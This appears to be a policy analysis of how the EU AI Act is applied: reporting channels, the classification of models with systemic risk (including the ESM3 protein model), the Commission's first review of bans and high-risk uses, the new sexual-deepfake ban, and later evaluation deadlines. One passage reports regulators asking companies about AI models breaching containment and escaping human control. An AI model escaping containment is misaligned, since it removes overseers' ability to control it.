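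Outside researchers have no reporting channel of their own. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the AI Office has opened. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, and the third channel is for companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. A university group that found a dangerous capability in a model it had only tested would not qualify for any of them.

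The best route for researchers is probably through individual panel members. Any member may start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office, and the members' public biographies show what each one works on. If three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. Researchers can also write to the AI Office directly, since the Commission does not need an alert to act.

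The panel can ask for a provider's internal documents, but a third of its members must authorise the request, and the member in charge of the task must show that the work is impossible without the documents. The AI Office can still refuse. No request is needed for a finding that anyone can reproduce with public access to the model. Reproducibility also matters for the vote, because most of the 31 members who have to agree will not be specialists in the risk concerned.

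### How a provider contests a classification

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can send counter-arguments with its notification. The provider must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. For a model designated on 1 March 2027, the provider could ask from 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could ask again from 1 June 2028. The Commission must take each request into account, but it does not have to reassess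 the model, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer.

Outside evaluations or progress in other models could supply the new reasons needed for reassessment. Progress elsewhere counts because the standard is relative, and a designated model may fall behind the leading models within months. But Article 52(5) allows reassessment only for models designated under Annex XIII. If a model is above the compute threshold and its provider's arguments against classification have failed, the provider has no equivalent right, even if the model is years old and far behind the frontier. The level of the threshold therefore matters more for old models than it first appears.

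### The case for classifying ESM3

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, apply these rules to a real model. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins, made by the company EvolutionaryScale. It represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. A user supplies part of this description and the model predicts the rest, much as a language model fills in missing words. The smallest version is free to download, while the two larger ones are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3 to carry the duties of a model with systemic risk because it might help someone design a biological weapon, but they conclude that the Act, as the Commission interprets it, probably does not cover the model.

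The three versions have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, and the training data came to 771 billion tokens. Neither the parameter counts nor the amount of training data is remarkable compared with those of the largest language models.

Qureshi and colleagues give a compute figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold, for the smallest version, but it almost certainly belongs to the largest. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, some 165 times less than the published figure. For the largest, with 98 billion parameters, it gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a single pass through the data, and about two and a half passes would reach the published figure. This likely error weakens the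 case, because the paper is mainly about the small version that anyone can download.

Criterion (d) of Annex XIII, on inputs and outputs, gives the strongest support. It mentions biological sequences, and peer-reviewed work presents ESM3 as a frontier model for protein design.

The evidence on capabilities is much thinner. Qureshi and colleagues used a seven-step account of a biological attack, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They based this on the model's documentation and ran no tests of their own. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and that the account simplifies practical barriers such as acquiring materials and laboratory access.

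Researchers disagree about whether making some steps of a biological attack easier matters. Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in 2025 that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. By contrast, the ESM3 paper relies on a 2020 model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who is now a member of the scientific panel. In that model, an attack succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements multiply. For example, using invented numbers, seven steps with a 50% chance each give a total chance of 0.8%. Raising four of them to 75% gives 4%, about five times as much. But if one of the remaining steps has a one-in-a-million chance, a five-fold increase still leaves a tiny risk. The Commission would need measurements of how much ESM3 helps and how hard the other steps are.

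The paper gives no evidence on reach, such as the number of business users or end-users. Even a count of registered users would miss people who downloaded the open version.

### Is a protein model general-purpose?

The Commission can apply Annex XIII to ESM3 only if ESM3 is a general-purpose AI model. Recital 98 provides the best argument that it has the generality and range of tasks the definition requires. Under that recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as sufficiently general. Even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. It can generate new proteins, predict their structure and annotate their function with little retraining.

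The Commission's guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their indicative test is training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text. ESM3 can do neither. On the corrected figure, the open version also used only about one-fifteenth of the threshold compute, although Qureshi and colleagues believed that it passed. The guidelines exclude models trained specifically to play chess or to model weather patterns or physical systems, and a protein model is more like these than like a chatbot. Taken literally, recital 98 would also make a large enough weather model general-purpose, which suggests that the number of parameters alone cannot settle the question.

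The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII gives only limited support to the case for ESM3. Language models can also read and write such sequences, so legislators may have been thinking of general models with an additional biological skill. ESM3 probably fails at this step, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, ideally combined with revised guidelines. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because a provider could easily challenge a decision that contradicted the Commission's published interpretation. Amending Annex XIII would not help, because the obstacle is the definition in Article 3. The more robust solution they describe, letting the Commission designate models that are not general-purpose, would require a legislative amendment.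 None of these steps would recall copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded, so the main benefit would come from controls on later versions.

### Alerts and decisions so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers in August 2026. The panel had no members until June 2026, so it could have issued alerts for at most the last two months of that period.

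As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a qualified alert or a designation under Annex XIII. It must keep a public list of models with systemic risk up to date, while protecting trade secrets, so a designation should normally become public. In August, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, but that designation does not affect how the AI Act classifies the model behind it.

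The AI Office has used its other powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The panel has contributed to this work without issuing an alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel supplied questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether any had affected the EU. On 23 November, the panel discussed the scope of its first work on several risks, including biological ones.

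## The first yearly review of the EU's bans and high-risk list

Each year, the Commission must assess the AI Act's banned practices and high-risk list and send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The first assessment was due in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The resulting *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026) is dated 20 May 2026, more than nine months later.

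Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported on 25 June 2025, before the deadline, that the Commission had moved the review to the autumn because the rules on general-purpose models were more urgent. He added that the first review would probably describe trends and not propose major changes. The public consultation still had more than three weeks to run, so the Commission did not yet have all the evidence.

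The yearly review of Annex III covers only the specific uses listed under its eight areas, such as education and law enforcement. The wider evaluation due by August 2028 will cover whether the annex needs a new area. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is outside the yearly review.

### The tests for changing each list

The Act gives no criteria for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred two conditions from the purpose of Article 5, both of which must be met. First, a new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way the existing bans do not cover. Second, other EU legislation must leave a gap that only a change to the AI Act would close. The Commission looks for "substantial evidence" that the practice is especially harmful and abusive, which is how a recital describes the practices already banned.

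These conditions guide only the Commission's own assessment. Parliament and Council can add a ban that the Commission never recommended.

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider factors including the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the data it processes, and the current and potential extent of harm. The Commission says technological novelty or public concern is not enough to justify adding a use.

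The incident data included several cases of AI cameras that detect traffic offences, a use similar to the law-enforcement uses in Annex III. The Commission judged the cameras less risky because traffic offences are mostly administrative and have less intrusive consequences than criminal offences. It used no scores and set no minimum number of people harmed. This gives officials a lot of discretion, and researchers can't know in advance how much harm would be enough for a use to be listed. A study that measures an unlisted use and a listed one in the same way would at least make the comparison that Article 7 requires.

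The Commission can also remove a use from the list, but it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Most respondents to the consultation did not support any removals.

### What governments and outside respondents contributed

The AI Office put its questions to the Member States at four meetings of subgroups of the European AI Board between 13 May and 5 June 2025. Most governments at the meeting on bans saw no need for new ones, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change the high-risk list, and seven wrote to say so. Their main reason was that it was too early to revise the rules. The bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody was enforcing them yet, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply at all.

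A few governments did raise specific uses. One suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. Others asked about therapy chatbots not covered by the rules on medical devices, personalised learning, and systems that help authorities decide on driving licences or permits for firearms and explosives. The Commission concluded that AI for independent learning mostly poses less risk than the listed uses, partly because it had found no incidents involving such systems.

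The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 150 of them from companies. Research institutes sent 11, universities 7 and think tanks 6, together about 4% of the total. Academics writing in a personal capacity sent another 28. These 52 responses make up less than a tenth of the total, and it is unlikely that all of them contained original research.

The consultation was mainly about how to implement the high-risk rules, with several questions on whether to change the two lists. Slightly more than 10% of respondents (about 55) proposed new bans, and around 20% (about 110) suggested changes to the high-risk list. The report also describes a substantial number as satisfied with the lists, but according to a footnote, the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. The report gives no separate figure for respondents who said they were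 satisfied. A company that answered only the questions about its own product would have been counted as satisfied with the existing bans. The consultation is therefore poor evidence of how many people want change, though it was a good way to collect proposals.

### How the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission relied mainly on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This database uses AI to collect reports of harm and near-harm from public sources, mostly news media. It contained 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them into six categories and analysed only two of the categories in detail.

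It published approximate shares, so the incident counts below are rough conversions. The share in the third row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Category | Share | Incidents | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Up to 1,900 | No further analysis |
| Covered by rules on regulated products, such as medical devices and cars | About 10% | 380 | No further analysis |
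| Covered by transparency duties, or hypothetical (two categories) | A little over 10% | 400 or more | No further analysis |
| Related to a banned practice, or possibly harmful enough for a new ban | About 20% | 760 | Comparison with Article 5 |
| Related to one of the high-risk areas | About 10% | 380 | Comparison with Annex III and Article 7 |

The first category included privacy violations, copyright disputes and military uses of AI. Many of the incidents in the last two rows involved practices or uses that were probably on the lists already, such as emotion recognition at work, software that scans job applications, and an algorithm that wrongly flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud. These cases suggest that the lists cover real problems, but they do not support extending the lists.

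The Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete, contains unverified reports and includes many incidents from outside Europe. The entries are also short summaries, so officials sometimes could not tell whether a ban or a listed use covered the case. The report therefore mostly uses phrases such as "a considerable number".

News coverage introduces a further bias that the report does not discuss. A faked video of a politician attracts reporters, whereas a person whose insurance application fails may never learn that an AI system assessed it. Consistent with this, the unresolved problems that the Commission identified from the incident data were sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation, which all make good news stories. Concerns about tenant screening, insurance and debt collection came from the consultation. Ranking risks by the number of incidents in this database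 would therefore be a mistake, because the count reflects press attention as well as harm.

The evidence was also almost a year old or older for incidents when the report came out, because it covered incidents only up to 31 May 2025 and submissions up to 18 July 2025.

### Hypothetical risks, laboratory tests and forecasts

The Commission excluded incidents that posed hypothetical risks and had caused no harm when the media reported them. It limited the detailed analysis to damage that an incident had caused or was reasonably likely to cause.

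Much research on AI risk would have trouble passing this filter. Suppose a team tests a companion chatbot with simulated teenage users and finds that it encourages self-harm in 5% of conversations. If a newspaper covered the study and the OECD monitor recorded it, the Commission might well classify it as hypothetical because no real teenager was involved. A forecast that such chatbots will cause a certain number of deaths by 2030 would almost certainly be classified that way too.

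Excluding speculative news articles about AI is defensible as a way to clean a database of press reports, because there are many of them and most contain no usable evidence. A ban is also a severe measure, and it seems reasonable to require more than a possibility of harm before imposing one.

However, the law does not require the review to exclude laboratory tests and forecasts. The Article 7 criteria include the potential extent of harm, and a recital refers to both the probability and severity of harm. Laboratory tests and forecasts are two of the main ways to estimate these before anyone gets hurt. The exclusion applied to only one part of the review, and researchers could still have sent such work to the consultation. The words "reasonably likely" also leave some room for this evidence. A test of a product already on the market, combined with figures on how many people use it and how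 they use it, could show that harm is likely even if the press has not reported any victims.

The filter becomes a bigger problem when the Commission treats a lack of incidents as a sign of low risk, as it did with personalised learning. This reasoning works fairly well for frequent and visible harms but badly for rare and severe ones, such as the failure of a power grid, because officials may learn very little about the risk from a lack of past incidents.

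Several respondents wanted a ban on emotion recognition in migration, which the Act currently classifies as high-risk. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules fail to protect fundamental rights. But those rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet have observed them failing. Until then, the only possible evidence is indirect, such as tests of how often these systems misread people from different backgrounds, or studies of similar safeguards in other fields.

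### One gap and ten topics to monitor

The only potential gap the Commission found in the bans concerns AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people do not cover these systems, because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

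That reasoning addresses only one of the Commission's two conditions. The report does not explain what gap other EU law leaves, although criminal law already covers some of the same conduct and the Digital Services Act covers the platforms where such images spread. The conclusion may well be right, but for a reason the Commission did not publish. Those laws mostly deal with offenders and platforms, while a ban in the AI Act can also reach the company that supplies the tool.

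It proposed no change to the high-risk list. Instead, it marked the following topics for monitoring.

| Topic | Source | Why the Commission did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Companion and mental-health chatbots | One government, consultation | Existing bans, product rules and transparency duties cover some cases |
| Emotion recognition outside work and education | Consultation | No evidence that high-risk rules are insufficient |
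| Dark patterns and addictive design | Consultation | Existing bans cover the worst cases, and other laws may cover more |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation, incidents | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Malware | One government | Other EU laws seem sufficient |
| Welfare, housing, utilities, insurance and emergency response | Consultation | Guidelines may clarify some cases, and data on actual harm are lacking |
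| Debt collection | Consultation | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Critical infrastructure beyond safety components | Consultation | Extent of use and harm unclear |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Transparency duties and other laws cover part of it |
| Licences and permits | One government | Little evidence of high risk |

The Commission did not say how much evidence it would take for a topic on this list to lead to an amendment. The scam entry gives the clearest indication of what it is waiting for. The existing bans cover a manipulative system only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" when the harm is financial. If they interpret it narrowly, the bans would miss many scams and the case for a new one would be stronger.

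The Commission's options also differ by topic. Critical infrastructure and political disinformation fall within existing areas of Annex III, so the Commission could add a specific use by delegated act. Companion chatbots probably fall outside all eight areas, unless they also recognise emotions. The Commission cannot create a new area by delegated act, and it does not have to review the areas until 2028. Adding companion chatbots to the high-risk list would therefore probably require a legislative amendment, however strong the evidence, even though they are among the topics on which the Commission most clearly asks for more evidence.

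### Did the review lead to the new ban?

The EU now bans exactly the practices that the Commission identified, but the dates make it very unlikely that the review led to the ban.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the package that became the 2026 amending regulation. Governments and members of Parliament added the ban later. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X after manipulated sexual images, and possibly child abuse material, had appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation concerned Grok, X's AI tool. Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI* describes a Council document of 11 February in which France and Spain proposed a new ban. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim of the Spanish proposal, according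 to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Finland objected that new bans could delay the whole package.

The first public result of the review came a month after the French and Spanish proposals. On 11 March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament. The Commission told him that the current bans did not cover sexual deepfakes and that it would complete the review in April. Two days later, the Council adopted its negotiating position, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament adopted position on Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. By 1 April, both the Council and Parliament were calling for a ban on sexual deepfakes, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

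Negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. The review appeared on 20 May, but one of its footnotes still described the package as under negotiation. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government website, says the review refers to the agreement, but the review's text does not mention it. Parliament approved the final law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July.

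The published report therefore cannot have caused the ban. The work behind it may have helped a little, through the letter. Opponents could have argued that the AI Act already prohibited these systems, and the letter made that argument much harder to defend. Overlap was a real concern, since Slovenia had warned against duplicating existing EU laws. But several governments had already taken a position when the letter came, and the ban would probably have passed without it.

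The images on X are a more likely cause than the Commission's report. In May 2025, most governments saw no need for new bans. Nine months later, and only weeks after the Grok investigation began, some of them were drafting one. The review's data stopped well before that episode. In the law's recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU mention the duty to keep Article 5 under review but do not cite the Commission's findings.

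EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans and used the wrong process, because Article 112 already provided a legitimate one. This criticism has some merit, since the yearly review has an evidence base and a stated test, whereas the amendment process had an August deadline that concerned other parts of the law. Belgium was itself waiting for the Council's lawyers to say whether the ban could go into this package.

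But using Article 112 would still have required a legislative amendment, and waiting for the review would have taken longer. If the Commission had proposed a ban on 20 May 2026, and Parliament and Council had acted as quickly as they did on the 2026 package, the ban would have entered into force in January 2027 at the earliest. Companies would probably then have had some months to prepare.

The stronger criticism is that the review was late. The incident data already included sexual deepfakes by May 2025, and several respondents raised them that summer. The Commission therefore had the evidence before the scandal, but it published its conclusion after legislators had dealt with the problem. If it had reported in August 2025, more than three months before it proposed its package, the package could have included a ban from the start.

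### What the new ban covers

The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, a compromise date. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* reports that Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, hoped the ban could start as early as July, while the Council proposed around February 2027.

One prohibition concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It covers images, video and audio, but not cartoons or physically impossible bodies. Editing an existing intimate image, for example by changing the background, does not count as manipulation under this prohibition if the edit doesn't make the image more revealing or explicit. The other prohibition concerns child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant.

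A company that supplies an AI system breaks the rules if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of an ordinary system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, regards the second situation as the important one for general image and video tools. It adds that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. Organisations that use an AI system break the rules only if they use it for the purpose of producing the material.

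Laboratory tests are much more useful here than they were in the review. An evaluator can check whether an outcome is reproducible by trying the same requests many times and recording how often the safeguards fail, without waiting for a victim to come forward. For child sexual abuse material, however, testers need legal advice before they begin, because producing it can be a crime. The recitals treat tests of a system's compliance as legitimate, but they tie this to a defence in national law.

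Consent is likely to be harder to test. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, warned that checking consent could create privacy risks and still fail to stop harmful content, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Has the 2026 assessment begun?

The Commission wrote in May that the next yearly assessment is due in 2026, without naming a month. As of early December, it does not appear to have announced the start of that assessment or opened a consultation for it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a 16 November meeting of the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders that advises on the Act. At the meeting, the AI Office gave updates on enforcement and other projects, and presented an overview of technical developments that included incidents. The newsletter's account of the meeting does not mention a second yearly assessment.

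The Commission began a consultation on high-risk classification in May 2026, but the consultation was about draft guidelines it had published on 19 May, the day before its report. Responses might still influence the review informally, because they describe uses that companies find hard to classify.

The Commission may have started work on the second assessment out of public view. In 2025, the first assessment began with a closed meeting with governments on 13 May, more than three weeks before the public consultation opened. The Commission has also promised to coordinate monitoring with national authorities ahead of the 2026 assessment, especially on the topics it marked. If it has done so, it is already receiving some evidence through channels that outside researchers cannot see.

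The first review took just over a year from that meeting to the final report. At the same pace, an assessment that began this month would appear in December 2027, when the rules for the uses in Annex III are due to start applying. The second review will therefore probably have little more evidence on the high-risk list than the first, but it should have more on the bans, which authorities have been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission expects a more substantive evaluation once the bans have applied for at least a year and common problems begin to emerge. It has asked the authorities that enforce the bans to consider whether Article 5 deals adequately with malicious uses.

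## The EU evaluations of 2028 and 2029 and the renewal of delegated powers

The yearly review covers only the bans and the high-risk list. Article 112 sets separate deadlines, from 2028 onwards, for reviewing wider questions about how the AI Act works. Legislators set these deadlines because technology develops quickly and applying the Act requires technical expertise (*Recital 174*, Mishcon de Reya). The timetable below is from the European Commission's copy of Article 112.

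| Due by | What the Commission must evaluate | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | Whether to extend the area headings of the high-risk list or add new ones | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | The list of AI systems with transparency duties under Article 50 | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Changes that would make supervision and governance more effective | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office: its functioning, powers and resources | Once |
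| 2 August 2028 | Progress on standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy | Every four years |
| 2 August 2028 | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | Every three years |
| 2 August 2029 | The whole Act, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency | Every four years |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement, again including the need for an agency | Once |

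The 2026 amending regulation did not change these dates. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex amends Article 111, on existing systems, and Article 113, on start dates, but not Article 112. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, gives the same deadlines for energy standards, codes of conduct and the 2031 assessment.

### What the evaluations can lead to

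The Act expressly provides for amendment proposals only alongside the 2029 and 2031 reports, and then only "where appropriate". For the other reports, Article 112(10) requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", in light of new technology and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. Any evaluation can therefore lead to a legislative proposal, but none has to. In the energy review, the Commission must also consider whether binding measures are needed.

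The Commission doesn't need a review to propose a change, either, as the 2026 package showed.

The 2028 evaluation matters most for uses outside the eight areas of the high-risk list, such as most companion chatbots. It is the first time the Commission is scheduled to consider adding an area, which would require a legislative amendment. If the Commission proposed an amendment in August 2028, and Parliament and Council moved as fast as they did on the 2026 regulation, it would become law in about April 2029, and companies would then need time to comply.

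As in the yearly review, the Commission must consider findings from EU bodies and outside sources, and national authorities must supply information on request. For the 2028 reports on the lists and on supervision, Article 112(4) also requires specific attention to four topics: the money, equipment and staff of national authorities, the penalties they have imposed, the state of technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market. Researchers could collect data on all four without access to any AI system.

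The AI Office must also develop an "objective and participative methodology" for judging risk levels and deciding what to add to the lists of bans, high-risk uses and transparency duties. This could matter more to researchers than any single deadline, because the Commission used no scores in its first yearly review and a published method would let outsiders design studies around it. However, the methodology, the duty to supply information and the duty to consider outside findings apply only to the evaluations in paragraphs 1 to 7 of the article, not to the 2031 assessment in paragraph 13.

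### The five-year limit on delegated powers

Article 97 sets a separate timetable for the Commission's powers to change the Act by delegated act. Most of these powers, including those over the compute threshold, the Annex XIII criteria and the high-risk list, last five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before the period ends. They then renew automatically for another five years, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends.

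The 2026 regulation added two powers that start later. One lets the Commission relax AI Act requirements for products where other EU law protects people equally well. The other lets it update the list of codes that describes which AI systems a testing body is competent to assess, and the text mentions "new scientific evidence" as a reason to do so.

| Step | Main powers | Powers added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
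| Period begins | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Commission's report due | About 1 November 2028 | About 27 October 2030 |
| Last day to object to renewal | About 1 May 2029 | About 27 April 2031 |
| Powers renew or end | About 1 August 2029 | About 27 July 2031 |

Parliament or the Council can revoke any of these powers at any time, so the renewal date gives them no new veto. The renewal is useful because it requires the Commission to report on the powers by a set date. Article 97 does not specify what the report must contain. If the Commission has not changed the compute threshold by November 2028, the report would be an obvious place to explain why.

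An objection to renewal would leave the compute threshold at its existing level, and only a legislative amendment could then change it. The yearly review of the bans and the high-risk list would probably stop too, because Article 112(1) requires it only until the delegation period ends. This would be odd for the bans, since the Commission can't change them by delegated act anyway.

The general evaluation is due on 2 August 2029, about a day after the main powers renew and three months after the last chance to object. Parliament and the Council will have to decide on renewal without it unless the Commission finishes early. They should by then have the narrower 2028 reports and the Commission's own account of its powers. Evidence that the Commission has used a power badly or failed to use it would be most useful to them between November 2028 and April 2029.

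### Less experience to evaluate

The 2026 regulation kept the evaluation dates but postponed some of the rules that the evaluations cover. The table shows how long each set of rules will have applied when the reports are due, with the original figures in brackets.

| Rules | Apply from | By 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2026) | 8 months (24) | 20 months (36) |
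| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (2 August 2027) | None (12 months) | 12 months (24) |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | 24 months | 36 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 36 months | 48 months |
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | 42 months | 54 months |

The loss is therefore mostly in the high-risk rules. In 2028 the Commission should have reasonable evidence on transparency duties and on the AI Office's supervision of model providers. By then the Office will have had full enforcement powers over those providers for two years. The 2026 regulation also gave the Office power to supervise many AI systems built on a provider's own model. The Office must publish its decisions on whether those systems comply, including any penalties, so outsiders will be able to count the decisions and see how long they took.

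The European Parliament and the Council of the EU said they postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The 2028 reports must cover four topics, including standards and the resources of those authorities. The Commission will therefore be able to explain in 2028 why the rules started late, but it will find it hard to judge whether they work.

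Adding a new area to the high-risk list depends only partly on such experience. Researchers can study the harm that companion chatbots do even though they are not on the list, and in some ways this is easier before any rules apply. But a case for listing them also has to assume that the high-risk requirements would reduce the harm, and nobody will have much evidence on that by August 2028. The Commission could then cite a lack of evidence, as it did for emotion recognition in migration.

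Tests run before the rules apply could fill part of the gap. According to Mondaq's summary of the 2026 changes, providers may now test high-risk AI for many regulated products in real-world conditions, outside supervised test environments (regulatory sandboxes). The results would be useful for the 2028 evaluation, when those products will have no compliance record. But they would come from companies that chose to take part, which are probably better prepared than average.

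The 2026 regulation moved AI-enabled machinery out of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 112 still covers machinery, but most of the practical experience will build up under the machinery law.

### Systems already on the market

Fewer systems will also have to comply than one would expect from the start dates. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to a system placed on the market or put into service before they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Postponing the rules for listed uses by sixteen months therefore extended this exemption to systems introduced during those months.

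According to a recital to the 2026 regulation, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the first unit was lawfully on the EU market before the cutoff date. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applications in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to new customers in 2029 or 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, though the bans would still apply.

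Critics told Tech Policy Press in April that this would leave many sensitive systems permanently outside the law. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, gave hiring systems as an example. Sergey Lagodinsky, the member of Parliament who had asked about the yearly review, said the delay created an incentive to launch the riskiest systems early, since those have the most obligations.

The exemption's importance will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies update most software often, and a hiring tool that nobody redesigns for years would probably lose customers. If authorities treat retraining on new data or replacing the underlying model as significant, many exemptions will be short. The recital is inconsistent on this point. One sentence lets sales continue while the design "remains unchanged", which would mean that any design change ends the exemption, but another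 ends it only after a significant change.

The main problem for the evaluations is that the official records will leave out exempt systems. Their providers won't have to report serious incidents under the high-risk rules, and authorities can't fine them for breaking requirements that don't apply to them. A low number of incidents or penalties in 2028 would therefore be very weak evidence that high-risk AI is safe.

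Companies choose when to launch, so exempt systems may differ from those that must comply for reasons other than the law. If Lagodinsky is right about the incentive, the exempt group will contain more of the risky systems to begin with, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate the benefits of the rules. Measuring the same systems before and after they lose the exemption would be more reliable.

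Public authorities are a partial exception, because providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This rule covers older systems in welfare, policing and border control. The deadline is a year after the general evaluation, so the 2031 assessment will be the first to include a year of experience with them.

### When the evidence has to exist

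A full Commission evaluation usually begins with a call for evidence, a short notice of what officials plan to examine. The call is open for about four weeks. A longer public questionnaire normally follows, often for twelve weeks. An outside contractor may carry out a supporting study with interviews, surveys and a review of existing research, which can take a year. Officials then set out the evidence in a staff working document, and the Commission adopts a shorter report for Parliament and the Council.

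Article 112 requires none of these steps, and the Commission does not always take them all. The European Commission's page *Reports on the application of the GDPR* (2024) lists a staff working document for the 2020 review of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but not for the 2024 review. If the Commission plans a full evaluation for August 2028, it would have to begin by about February 2027 to allow a year for the contractor and six months for drafting and approval. A supporting study is probably the best opportunity for academic work to be considered, because the contractor has time to look for it.

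The GDPR also provides a way to estimate the last date for new evidence. The European Commission published its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) on 25 July 2024, but the report's figures on cooperation between national authorities stop at 3 November 2023, almost nine months earlier. The Council adopted its position in December 2023.

If the Commission needs the same interval for the AI Act and publishes on 2 August 2028, its data will stop around 10 November 2027, three weeks before the rules for listed high-risk uses start. If it publishes two months late, the data could run until about 11 January 2028 and cover almost six weeks of those rules in practice. The eight months in the table above are therefore close to a best case. If the 2029 general evaluation is published on time, the same interval would give about eleven months of data on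 the rules in practice for listed uses and three for regulated products.

The Commission could work faster, particularly if it collects figures directly from national authorities. But it published its first yearly review more slowly, nearly a year after the incident data ended. Research for the 2028 reports should probably be public by autumn 2027, and research for the general evaluation by autumn 2028.

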